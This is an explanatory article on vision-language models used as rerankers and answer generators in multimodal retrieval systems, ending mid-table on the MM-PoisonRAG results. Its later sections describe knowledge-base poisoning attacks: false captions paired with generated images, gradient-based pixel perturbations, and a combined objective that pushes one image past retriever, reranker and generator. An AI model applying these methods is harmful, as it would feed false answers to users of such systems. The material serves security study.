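# Vision-language models as rerankers and answer generators in retrieval systems, and how adversarial inputs affect them

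## How a vision-language model comes to rank and answer in a retrieval system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches material from an external collection and a language model uses it to answer a question. *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey by Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), lists the shortcomings that RAG addresses: a language model's stored knowledge goes out of date, the model sometimes makes up facts, and readers cannot trace its answers to a source. RAG began with text, but much of what people look up is pictorial, such as product photographs, charts, and scanned reports whose tables lose their meaning when converted to plain text. Researchers have therefore built retrieval systems over images. In many of these, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images as input, reorders the retrieved material and writes the answer.

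The collection is called the knowledge base, and each item in it is an entry, which can be an image, an image with its caption, or a scanned page. Many knowledge bases accept entries from outsiders, such as a seller's product picture in a shop or a contributor's photograph in a public archive. *MM-POISONRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) bases its attacks on this openness, since anyone who can add an entry can try to influence both the ranking and the answer. A poisoned entry is one that an attacker has added for this purpose, and its carrier is the part that holds the false claim or the instruction (the pixels, the caption or the metadata). Whether the attack can succeed depends first on which component of the system reads the carrier.

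### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through layers of attention, where each position takes in information from others. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

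A VLM adds two components in front of the language model. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each. A connector then converts these vectors to the size and form of the language model's own token vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a very simple connector. Their model, LLaVA, joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model with a single matrix W, which converts the patch vectors Z into visual tokens H = W·Z. They first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images with suitable responses. The same group's LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each image becomes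 a grid of 24 by 24 vectors, or 576 visual tokens (*Imp*, 2024).

Alibaba's Qwen-VL is the other model family that recurs in the attack literature. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-VL*, use a connector that compresses the patch vectors of any image to exactly 256. The connector has only 0.08 billion of the model's 9.6 billion parameters, while the language model has 7.7 billion and the image encoder 1.9 billion. Special markers show where the image content begins and ends. The training data mixed several images with text in one input, and a generator must handle such inputs to answer from more than one retrieved picture. Qwen-VL-Chat is the version that the group trained further to follow instructions.

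These models date from 2023, and their successors are much stronger but keep the three-part design. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges neighbouring patch vectors in groups of four, and the number of tokens grows with the size of the image. An image of 896 by 896 pixels takes up 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL, according to *VTCBench* (2025). The newer model also adds features from three levels of the image encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The same report says Qwen3-VL accepts about 256,000 tokens of mixed text and images, which is enough for over 300 such images at 784 tokens each.

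*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors of Qwen2.5-VL as entering the language model's context just like the embedding of any other token. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* that attention computes interactions between all pairs of tokens uniformly. This shared processing lets a VLM answer questions about a picture. It also means that the operator's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved caption and any words visible inside a retrieved image arrive in one stream. Markers may show where an image starts, but they do not stop its tokens from affecting everything that follows. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in material that the model was meant to treat as data.

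### A space that texts and images share

To search a million pictures with a sentence, a system needs some cheap way of comparing sentences with pictures. The standard answer is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors have the same length. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image vector *u* and a text vector *v*,

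cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. *Generative Models* (2026) explains the training. Take a batch of N images with their N captions, compute all N × N similarities, then adjust both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the mismatched pairs lower. CLIP's training set held 400 million pairs, by the account in *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023). The result is a shared embedding space, in which a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" lie near each other.

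Ha and colleagues found that image vectors and question vectors still form two distinct clusters in this space. A matching image may therefore lie some distance from its question, but retrieval works as long as other images are farther away. An attacker could exploit this gap by moving an image's vector into the question cluster, where it would be close to all the questions.

CLIP is no longer the only choice for retrieval. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) presents retrieval models made from VLMs of the Qwen3.5 series. Its developers remove the part that predicts words and use the vector at the last token as a summary of the input. These models are much larger than CLIP, but, as with CLIP, the vector is computed before anyone asks a question.

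### One question, three stages

Suppose a tourist office keeps five captioned photographs and a visitor types the question "What colour is the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" The place, the collection and the scores are invented. The system runs a retriever, then a reranker, then a generator, as Ha and colleagues describe.

| Entry | Photograph | Caption | Similarity (retriever) | Relevance (reranker) |
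|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red lighthouse, close up | Port Ellery light | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| B | White lighthouse, blue sky | Cape Sorrel light | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| C | Fishing boats, small red tower behind | Port Ellery harbour | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| D | Stone cottage | Keeper's cottage, Port Ellery | 0.18 | not scored |
| E | Plate of mussels | Lunch on the quay | 0.11 | not scored |

The retriever turns the question into a vector, compares it with the five stored image vectors and returns the best three, B, A and C, in that order. B comes first because it shows a handsome lighthouse and its image vector doesn't include the caption. The reranker, a VLM, then receives the question with one candidate at a time, both picture and caption, and gives each a relevance score, here the probability of a one-word "yes". B drops to the bottom because its caption names the wrong place. If the system keeps only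 the best candidate, the generator receives the question and entry A and answers that the lighthouse is red. What the generator learned about lighthouses in training also affects the answer, and may agree or conflict with the picture.

The reranker judges relevance more accurately than the retriever, but running it on every image would take too much computation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, encode every image once, in advance, and store the vectors in an index. For each question, the system then runs the text encoder once and computes inner products, which is fast even over large collections. The reranker can't process images in advance because how it interprets an image depends on the question. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, so reranking a million photographs would mean processing 576 million visual tokens for one question, compared with 11,520 for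 a shortlist of twenty.

The separately computed vector takes little compute, but that one list of numbers has to serve every question later asked about the image. Chen and colleagues report that CLIP has trouble with rare names and specialist terms, and they attribute the reranker's advantage to its processing the question, caption and picture together. In the example, attention can relate "Port Ellery" in the question to the same words in a caption while it relates "colour" to the pixels. But the reranker can only choose among the candidates that reach it, so it could not have recovered A if A had scored 0.15 in the first stage.

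An attacker's entry must pass the same two stages. Suppose someone adds a sixth entry, a lighthouse photograph with a caption that gives the wrong colour for Port Ellery. To make the shortlist of three, its image vector must score above C's 0.25, and the caption does not affect that score. The entry must then outscore A in the reranker, where the caption may well be decisive.

### What the search compares

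The tourist office's system searches by image vector, which is one of several designs. Which carriers can work depends on the design. *A Survey on Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mei, Mo and colleagues, 2025) traces how the field moved from one design to the next.

The earliest systems searched by generated caption. When an image entered the collection, a captioning model wrote a description of it, which the system handled like any other text, so all the usual text-search methods still worked. But generated captions are usually coarse. If a caption mentioned a lighthouse and left out its colour, the rest of the system could not recover that detail. Later systems keep the original image, search by its vector or by vector and caption together, and pass the image itself to a VLM at the end.

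Some retrieval systems search screenshots of document pages instead of extracted text. Abootorabi and colleagues credit ColPali, a 2024 retrieval model, with starting this line of work. ColPali uses a VLM to compute vectors for patches of each page, without character recognition, so layout, tables and typography all affect the search.

| Design | Retriever reads | Reranker (if any) reads | Generator reads |
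|---|---|---|---|
| Image vector | Pixels | Pixels and caption | Pixels and caption |
| Generated caption, image discarded | Generated caption | Generated caption | Generated caption |
| Generated caption, image kept | Generated caption, sometimes also pixels | Pixels and caption | Pixels and caption |
| Page scans | Pixels of the page | Pixels of the page | Pixels of the page |

Some systems depart from these patterns. In the pipeline used in *HV-Attack* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the stored vector of a captioned image is the sum of its image vector and its caption vector, so the caption affects the first stage. A model receives metadata such as a date, file name or price only if the builder copies it into the input text. Online shops commonly do this, since a ranking model's input there normally includes the product's title and description.

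An attack can only work on a stage that reads the form it takes, such as text or pixels. A false caption has no effect on a retriever that compares pixels, and Ha and colleagues give this as the reason why methods for poisoning text-only systems do not simply carry over. An attacker may be able to get around this just by attaching the caption to a suitable photograph. A perturbation is a small pixel change computed to alter a model's output. In systems that convert images to captions, the captioning model is the first to process it. If the system then discards the image, the perturbation can affect later stages only by changing the caption. In page scans, printed falsehoods, printed instructions and invisible perturbations are all pixels, and every stage reads them.

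### Ways in, and degrees of access

Most published attacks assume that the attacker adds new entries to the knowledge base. In the attack by Ha and colleagues, the attacker can insert a limited number of image-caption pairs but cannot change existing ones, which is roughly the position of a contributor to a public collection. An attacker can also change the text beside an existing image, as a seller can with a product listing. This leaves the image, and any vector the system computed from it alone, unchanged. Luo and colleagues instead leave the knowledge base alone and perturb only the image that a user submits with a question, so that the retriever fetches irrelevant entries and the generator misreads the image.

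Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the models. White-box access means having a model's weights and being able to compute its gradients, which measure how the output would change with a slight change in each input value. Black-box access means having neither. An attacker may have white-box access to some components of a retrieval system and not others, so Ha and colleagues test one attacker with white-box access to the retriever alone and another with access to all three stages. White-box access to a retriever is plausible because the weights of CLIP, LLaVA and Qwen-VL are public, and an outsider who knows or guesses which model a system uses can compute gradients on a private copy. Otherwise, the attacker can optimise against a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that the attack also works on the real one.

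Neither label covers whether the attacker knows the questions. Ha and colleagues allow their attacker to know the questions of the target task, even in the black-box setting. That seems a mild assumption for a shop, where thousands of people ask for much the same thing. It is a strong one for an archive that answers unpredictable research questions, and a success rate measured under it may be a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed there.

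### Why pixels yield to small steps

Gradients are worth more against images than against text. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and each can move a little without anyone noticing. Let *s*(*x*) be some score that an attacker wants to raise, such as the similarity between image *x* and a question, and let *gᵢ* be the gradient of that score with respect to the *i*-th pixel value. For a small change δ,

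*s*(*x* + δ) ≈ *s*(*x*) + Σ *gᵢ* δ*ᵢ*.

If no value may move by more than ε, moving each one by ε in the direction of its gradient gives the largest total gain under this approximation, ε Σ |*gᵢ*|. An image of 336 by 336 pixels in three colours has 338,688 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. The approximation holds only near the point where the gradient was computed, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

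An attacker can't follow a gradient smoothly in this way with text, because a caption consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and nothing lies halfway between "red" and "green". A gradient can indicate a promising direction in the space of token vectors, but there is usually no token at the resulting point. The attacker has to swap in a real token, run the model again and check whether the score rose, then repeat this for other tokens. Anyone who reads the caption can also see each swap.

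Wang and colleagues replaced words in a prompt with synonyms, added random noise to an image, and found that the noise shifted the model's output probabilities more. They also derive a bound that points the same way, under an assumption about how smoothly the text encoder behaves. This suggests that the model is more sensitive to changes in images than in text, though it is hard to say how much noise is equivalent to one synonym replacement. Luo and colleagues found that strong random noise only slightly reduced a fine-tuned retriever's performance, so noise that shifts probabilities may not change a ranking. Results for random noise also may not apply to computed perturbations. With white-box access, Wang and colleagues made four open VLMs produce a chosen text in about 90% of attempts, but they gave the image directly to the model, with no retriever or reranker in between.

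The discreteness of text protects a caption only against this kind of optimisation. An attacker can still write a false claim into a caption without access to the models.

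## RagVL and Qwen3-VL-Reranker: scoring relevance with one word

A VLM produces text, but a reranker has to give each candidate a number. The common solution is to ask the model a yes-or-no question and measure how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" before it writes anything. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with RagVL, a system in which CLIP retrieves images, one VLM reranks them and another writes the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Reranker, released in January 2026, accepts many more kinds of input but computes its score with the same formula.

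### From one word to a score

RagVL's reranker takes in an image, its caption and the user's question. A fixed sentence follows: "Based on the image and its caption, is the image relevant to the question?" The prompt ends with a request to answer yes or no. For the next position the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw number that it would normally convert into a probability. RagVL uses only two of these logits, *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and calculates

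*p* = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(*z*(yes)) gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*)), where *g* = *z*(yes) − *z*(no).

The score therefore depends only on the gap *g* between the two logits. It is 0.5 when *g* is zero and increases with *g*. Because the score ignores the logits of all other words, *p* can be high even when the model gives little probability to either answer, as long as "yes" is much more probable than "no".

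Suppose a photograph has a "yes" logit of 4.0 and a "no" logit of 2.5. The gap is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. A second photograph with a gap of 2.0 scores 0.88 and ranks higher. If a change to the first photograph or its caption raises its gap to 2.5, its score becomes 0.92 and the order reverses. In the tourist office's shortlist, entry A's score of 0.93 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6, and entry B's score of 0.06 to a gap of about −2.8. A shift of one can reorder close candidates, but B's gap would have to rise by more than five for B to overtake A.

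### Training on right and nearly right images

The models that Chen and colleagues tested were poor rerankers until they were trained for the task. The training questions came from WebQA, where each question needs one or two images to answer, and from the image questions in MultimodalQA, which need exactly one. For each question, the model had to answer "yes" to the right images and "no" to hard negatives, which are wrong images that resemble the right ones. For a question about the carvings on the Palace of the Governor at Uxmal, a hard negative might show the same palace from another spot.

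In the test, CLIP supplied 20 candidate images for each question, and the reranker chose two for WebQA and one for MultimodalQA. Recall is the percentage of relevant images that the reranker chose.

| Reranker | WebQA | MultimodalQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP's own order) | 57.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, untrained | 47.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, trained | 80.1 | 91.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B), untrained | 45.4 | 72.6 |
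| LLaVA-1.5 (13B), trained | 79.7 | 98.3 |
| InternVL2 (1B), untrained | 35.0 | 47.4 |
| InternVL2 (1B), trained | 82.0 | 98.3 |

Before training, all three models ranked the images worse than CLIP's original order. After training, two of them reached 98.3% recall on MultimodalQA, the highest possible because CLIP's 20 candidates contained only that share of the relevant images. The maximum possible recall on WebQA was 90.3%. The smallest model did at least as well as the others, and 2.5% of the WebQA training data was enough for a 2-billion-parameter model to outperform InternVL-G, a strong image-text retriever. Because so little data was needed, training probably teaches the model to score relevance on a usable scale more than to recognise things in pictures.

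Much of the gain came from the captions. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 without captions, its recall on WebQA was 54.5%, below CLIP's. With captions, it was 79.7%. They note that the captions in both collections are mostly names of objects or places, which often can't be determined from a photograph. The reranker beat CLIP only with captions, so whoever writes them controls the input its advantage depended on, although the experiment used only genuine captions.

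### Discarding weak candidates

A reranker that always keeps its two best candidates will keep bad ones when nothing better is available. RagVL can therefore discard any image whose score falls below a threshold. The obvious threshold is 0.5, where the logits of "yes" and "no" are equal. It would remove entry C, the harbour view with a score of 0.48, from the tourist office's shortlist. Chen and colleagues also derived a stricter threshold from validation data by plotting the score distributions of correct and incorrect images and taking the point where the two curves crossed.

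With InternVL2 (2B) as the reranker on WebQA, the threshold of 0.5 raised precision, the share of retained images that are relevant, from 59.3% to 74.9%. Recall fell only from 82.1% to 80.6%. The stricter threshold raised precision to 88.3% but cut recall to 68.3%, and the generator's answers were hardly better than with the 0.5 threshold.

A threshold removes only low-scoring candidates, so a well-made poisoned entry would pass it. A strict threshold might even help an attacker by discarding unpoisoned images with middling scores, which could leave the generator with a high-scoring poisoned entry and nothing that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues did not test this case.

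### Training the generator to ignore distractions

Some irrelevant images still get past the reranker, so Chen and colleagues also trained the generator to handle them. Their method, noise-injected training, has two parts.

At the level of the data, they added a hard negative to every WebQA training question that needed only one image. The generator then always received two images and had to work out which to use. At the level of tokens, they made a blurred copy of each image by adding random noise, ran the model on both versions and compared the logits for each token of the correct answer:

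*w* = *z*(token, given the original image) − *z*(token, given the blurred image).

A large *w* means the word depends on the picture. In the lighthouse question, "red" should have a large *w* and "the" a small one. After smoothing, these values became weights in the training objective, so errors on words that depend on the picture counted for more.

Most of the gain from this training came from ordinary fine-tuning on the task. With InternVL2 (2B) and the threshold of 0.5, accuracy on WebQA rose from 46.6% to 64.3%, close to the 66.4% that the trained generator reached when given exactly the right images. When Chen and colleagues removed both kinds of noise and kept the fine-tuning, accuracy was still 62.4%, so the noise added about two points. With LLaVA-1.5, it added about one point.

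The method targets irrelevant images, and Chen and colleagues did not test it against adversarial ones. The generator learns to ignore hard negatives, which are real but unhelpful images, because they do not fit the question. A poisoned entry would fit the question but supply a false answer. The token weights might make the generator more likely to repeat that answer, since they train it to rely more on what the image shows.

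RagVL normally uses separately trained models for ranking and answering. Chen and colleagues also trained a single LLaVA-1.5 to do both, using a mix of ranking and answering examples. It reached 65.6% accuracy on WebQA, compared with 68.0% for separate models. A single model takes fewer resources to run, but an attacker would have only one set of weights to study.

### Qwen3-VL-Reranker

RagVL's question was written for captioned images. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker that handles more kinds of input. The query and the candidate can each be text, an image, a video or a mixture, with up to 32,768 tokens of input. The reranker comes in two sizes, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, and supports more than 30 languages.

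The prompt's fixed system message tells the model to judge whether a document meets the requirements of a query and an instruction, and to answer only "yes" or "no". The user message contains labelled fields for the instruction, the query and the candidate, which is labelled as a document whatever its form. The instruction defines relevance for the task, such as finding a screenshot that helps with the user's question. An operator can adapt the reranker to a new kind of search by rewriting this one-sentence instruction.

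The training objective is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word,

*L* = −log *p*(*l* | *I*, *q*, *d*),

where *I* is the instruction, *q* the query, *d* the candidate and *l* the label, "yes" or "no". To find hard negatives, Li and colleagues ran an embedding model over each collection and took high-ranking candidates that had no label as relevant. They left out those that scored above the average of the correct candidates by more than a small margin, because many of these were probably relevant entries that nobody had labelled. This is a sensible way to clean data. It also means that the reranker saw hardly any wrong candidates that were clearly more similar to the query than the right ones, and a poisoned entry optimised to get past the retriever could be of just that kind.

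Li and colleagues then used the finished reranker to train Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the retriever that runs before it. The reranker scored a set of candidates, and the retriever was trained to reproduce the distribution of those scores. This made the retriever better at finding images and pages, but it may also have made the two stages less independent, so that an entry that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. This is a guess based on the design, and it would take an experiment to settle.

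For the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B retrieved 100 candidates for each query. In the table, the image and video figures are the percentage of queries for which the right item ranked first. The page-scan figures are nDCG scores, which range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant items rank nearer the top.

| Model | Images (MMEB-V2) | Video (MMEB-V2) | Page scans (MMEB-V2) | Page scans (ViDoRe V3) |
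|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 74.8 | 53.6 | 79.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B | 74.0 | 53.2 | 83.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B | 78.2 | 61.0 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

Both sizes of Li and colleagues' reranker outperform the retriever by a wide margin on page scans, but the smaller one (2B) is slightly worse than the retriever on images and video. This contradicts their statement that the rerankers consistently outperform the retriever. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision*, also found the 2B reranker slightly worse on images. In their own run with 16 candidates per query, it scored 74.5 and the retriever scored 74.9.

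Shopping is a harder test. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MIPR*, collected 3,522 queries from Chinese shopping searches in which a user sends a photograph and describes a need without naming a product. One example is a picture of a rusty kitchen knife with a question about making it look new. Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B was the best of the four rerankers they tested, raising nDCG from 49.2 to 60.1. A perfect reordering of the same 50 candidates would have reached 86.0, so even without an attacker, the reranker leaves many good products below worse ones.

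*Pix2Evidence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from 28.2 million screenshots of parts of Wikipedia pages. The system uses Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B, without further training, to pick three of the five screenshots that the retriever returns. Reranking raised accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 73.4% to 77.6%. It helped a little on two other benchmarks and made almost no difference on a third, but it lowered accuracy on MMSearch from 26.0% to 23.0%.

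### One candidate at a time, or all together

RagVL and Qwen3-VL-Reranker score candidates pointwise, or one at a time, so ranking 20 candidates takes 20 runs of the model. On four A100 GPUs, RagVL took 1.2 seconds per question with CLIP's ranking alone, 5.1 seconds with a 2-billion-parameter reranker and 6.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5 (13B).

*miniReranker* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation mainly by putting the image before the question in the prompt. In these models, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so if the question comes first, the system has to recompute the image's vectors for every new question. With the image first, it can compute them once, before anyone asks a question, and store them. It still has to process each question together with the stored vectors.

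Fan and colleagues also stopped the 2-billion-parameter model after 16 of its 28 layers, removed half of the visual tokens, and let the question and the candidate interact only from the eighth layer on. Reranking 100 candidates for one query then took less than 15% of the original time for images and less than 1% for video. The model kept about 96% of its accuracy.

The alternative is listwise scoring, where the model sees all candidates in one prompt. Liu, Zhang and Xiao label 16 candidates with the letters A to P and ask which one best matches the query. They then turn the logits of the letters into probabilities,

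*p*(*j*) = exp(*z*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*k*)),

where the sum runs over all the letters, and rank the candidates by the result. The probabilities add up to one, so a candidate can gain only if others lose.

They tried both kinds of question on Qwen3.8-27B, a general model not trained as a reranker. On the image tasks, asking it to choose one image put the right one first for 76.8% of queries. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each image did so for 69.5%, fewer than the retriever alone (74.9%). They suggest this is probably because, without training for this, the model's answers to 16 separate questions are not on a common scale. RagVL's untrained models failed in the same way. In *MIPR*, however, Li and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions, which raised nDCG from the retriever's 49.2 to 54.8, perhaps because the retriever's ranking was weaker and so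 easier to improve.

With the single choice, the 27-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B on all three benchmarks and came within 1.6 points of the 8B version on each. But it is much larger than either and from a newer generation, so, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not show that listwise scoring itself is better. Size clearly matters, because when they gave the same task to Google's Gemma 4 models, the two smallest made the retriever's order worse on every benchmark.

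Listwise scoring does not save much computation either. Sixteen pages take up about 29,000 tokens whether they are in one prompt or split across sixteen. Choosing from all 16 pages in one prompt took 3.97 seconds per query on one H200 processor. Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B took 3.67 seconds, or 2.61 when it scored the 16 pairs as a batch. However, with listwise scoring, a system that already runs a large VLM as its generator needs no second model.

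The choice between pointwise and listwise reranking probably matters for security as well. A poisoned entry can change only its own score in a pointwise system, but in a listwise prompt the model reads it together with the other candidates, so it could in principle affect how the model interprets them. Models of this kind are also known to be biased towards some positions in a list. Liu and colleagues always presented the candidates in the retriever's order, so an entry that the retriever ranked highly might benefit again from its place in the prompt. They did not vary the order or include hostile candidates, so both effects remain conjectures here.

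### What the design leaves open to an attacker

The published templates for all these rerankers put the candidate's content in the same prompt as the instruction. In Qwen3-VL-Reranker's template, the sentence that defines relevance and the candidate share a single message, with only a text label between them. An operator cannot simply isolate the candidate, because the model needs attention between the query and the candidate to compare them. When Fan and colleagues blocked that attention in a 2-billion-parameter model, its benchmark score fell from 61.5 to 5.5, which is no better than guessing. A model might therefore obey a caption that orders it to answer "yes", but this is an inference from the shared prompt, and training on millions of ordinary pairs could make that more or less likely.

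The score also comes down to two logits, or to sixteen in the listwise prompt. This is a matter of definition and needs no experiment. To change a written answer, an attacker has to influence a whole series of words, whereas here a single number decides. With white-box access the attacker can compute how that number responds to each pixel *x*, since

∂*p*/∂*x* = *p*(1 − *p*) · ∂*g*/∂*x*.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 0.5, so a given change in the gap moves a score near 0.5 the most. But a ranking depends only on which gap is larger, so a small increase can change the order of two candidates that both score above 0.9. Ha and colleagues attack this score directly to investigate how large an increase an attacker can obtain, and studies of product ranking investigate the same question for online shops.

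Some evidence suggests that the relevance score depends on more than the content. Fan and colleagues gave an untrained 2-billion-parameter model the same material in different orders. Its benchmark score was 61.5 with the query first, 52.7 with the candidate first and 63.6 with the visual item first, whether that was the query or the candidate. Training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. Because the developers made only harmless changes, the results show sensitivity to layout but provide little evidence about resistance to a deliberate attack.

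The remaining weakness is that the score measures relevance, and a relevant entry can be false. The experiments do show that even honest entries can be relevant without being useful. A new knife is relevant to a question about a rusty one but does not restore it, and in *MIPR* the retrievers placed at least one such related product in the top ten for about nine in ten of the queries where one existed. In *Pix2Evidence*, Liu and colleagues point out that a screenshot can match the topic of a question without containing the answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, their reranker reduced the share of questions for which the system found the right article from 60.6% to 57.8%, while the share of correct answers rose slightly.

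Neither paper tested false entries, so whether these rerankers would catch them has to be inferred from how they work. RagVL was trained to answer "no" to the wrong picture, but its training included no examples of the right picture with a deliberately false caption. Asking for accuracy in Qwen3-VL-Reranker's instruction might help in some cases, but a pointwise reranker can check a claim only against the rest of the same entry and what the model learned in training. It processes each candidate separately, so it cannot detect that two of them disagree. In the tourist office example, the false sixth caption names a colour, so it addresses the question more directly than the accurate "Port Ellery light" and could well receive the higher score.

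## MM-PoisonRAG: attacking LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles

In a paper first circulated in February 2025 and published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Ha and colleagues tested how a VLM reranker treats deliberately false entries. They used RagVL's three-stage pipeline, with one VLM as both reranker and generator, and added the false entries to the knowledge base. They measured which entries reached the generator as well as what it answered, so their results show at which stage each attack took effect.

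### The test system

CLIP retrieves five candidates, and the VLM scores each with the yes-or-no question. The same VLM then generates an answer using the top-scoring entry on MultimodalQA or the top two on WebQA. Ha and colleagues ran the whole system once with LLaVA and once with Qwen-VL-Chat.

RagVL's reranker chose from 20 candidates, whereas a shortlist of five leaves out many relevant WebQA images even without an attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CLIP's top five images on WebQA contained 72.0% of the relevant ones, compared with 90.3% for the top 20. On MultimodalQA, the figures were 94.4% and 98.3%.

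Four measures recur below. True recall is the share of relevant entries that reach the generator, and poisoned recall is the same share for poisoned entries. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, where correct means an exact match with the reference answer for MultimodalQA and an overlap in key entities with the reference answer for WebQA. Both criteria come from Chen and colleagues. Attack success rate is the share of questions to which the generator gives the particular false answer the attacker wants, and it applies only when the attacker has such an answer in mind.

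Ha and colleagues kept only questions that both models got wrong without retrieval. This makes the results easier to interpret, since a correct answer probably comes from the retrieved entries. It also removes every case in which the model's own knowledge might have contradicted the poisoned entries, which is a large group. Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 (13B) answered 42.6% of their MultimodalQA test questions correctly without retrieval. If an attack succeeds on half of the questions that such a model cannot answer, its success rate over all questions could be anywhere from 29%, if it always fails on the questions the model can answer, to about 50%, if it succeeds on those just as often. *Vis-Poison* (2026), a later study of poisoned images, reports separate results for questions the model can and cannot answer without retrieval.

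### Four attacks

Two of the attacks are local, meaning each poisoned entry targets one question and supports one false answer. The other two are global and are meant to spoil the answers to all questions at once.

| Attack | Goal | Access to the models | Poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box local | A chosen false answer | None | One per question |
| Retriever-optimised local | A chosen false answer | White-box, retriever | One per question |
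| Retriever-only global | Wrong answers to all questions | White-box, retriever | Five in total |
| Full-access global | Wrong answers to all questions | White-box, all three stages | One in total |

In the black-box local attack, the attacker pairs a false caption with a generated image that agrees with it, without any optimisation. For the tourist office, this might be a convincing picture of a green lighthouse with a caption placing it at Port Ellery. The image matters because CLIP does not encode the caption, which is why Ha and colleagues treat text-only poisoning as a separate, weaker starting point. The second local attack perturbs such an image to move its vector closer to that of the target question.

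The global attacks require an image that scores well whatever the question is, even if it shows nothing relevant. This is easier to achieve than one would expect because of the geometry of the shared embedding space.

### One objective for three stages

For the full-access attack, Ha and colleagues combine three goals in one quantity and adjust the pixels of a single image *x* to increase it. In slightly simplified notation,

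*J*(*x*) = λ₁ Σ cos(*u*(*x*), *vᵢ*) + λ₂ Σ log *P*("yes" | *qᵢ*, *x*, *t*) + λ₃ Σ log *P*(*y*\* | *qᵢ*, *Xᵢ*).

Each sum runs over the questions *qᵢ*. CLIP maps the image to the vector *u*(*x*) and each question to the vector *vᵢ*. The caption is *t*, and *Xᵢ* is the material that the generator receives, including the poisoned entry. The reply *y*\* is fixed and useless, such as an apology. The weights λ set how much each goal counts.

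The retriever term rewards an image for being similar to all the questions together. Scale every question vector to length one and call their average *m*. The mean similarity between the image and the questions is then

(1/*n*) Σ cos(*u*, *vᵢ*) = (*u* / ‖*u*‖) · *m*,

so the attacker has only one target however many questions there are, namely the direction of *m*. An image vector that points exactly that way has a mean similarity of ‖*m*‖, and ‖*m*‖² equals the average similarity between pairs of questions (counting each question's similarity of one with itself). If questions have an average similarity of 0.5 with one another, to take an invented figure, the ideal image scores about 0.71. In the tourist office's table the best photograph scored 0.31.

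Because questions form their own cluster in CLIP's space, an image moved towards *m* can rank above every genuine photograph without resembling the subject of any question. Using the average does not guarantee this for every question, and the attack might fail on an unusual one far from the rest. There may also be no image whose vector points exactly along *m*, but the attacker only has to get closer than the genuine images.

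The reranker term rewards the image when the VLM's next word is likely to be "yes". If "yes" and "no" are treated as the only possible replies, with *p* the relevance score and *g* the gap between the two logits, the gradient of the term for one question is

∂ log *p* / ∂*x* = (1 − *p*) · ∂*g*/∂*x*.

This is largest when the reranker rates the entry as irrelevant and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches one. Once the entry scores well, the term hardly affects the pixels, so the optimisation mostly serves the other goals.

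The generator term raises the probability of the useless reply. The other two terms only get the entry into the prompt, while this one is meant to make the image determine what the model writes, even if the prompt also contains a genuine entry.

All three terms depend on the same pixels, so a change that improves one can worsen another. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives the objective of the retriever-only global attack. If the remaining sum also contains only one question, the result is the objective of the retriever-optimised local attack.

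### How the reranker treats a plausible falsehood

The local attacks on MultimodalQA show the reranker's role most clearly. The table gives poisoned recall in percent. With the retriever alone, the top image goes to the generator. With the reranker, the VLM reads the images and captions of the top five results and picks one.

| Poisoned entry | Retriever alone | LLaVA reranks | Qwen-VL-Chat reranks |
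|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, no optimisation (black-box) | 36.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
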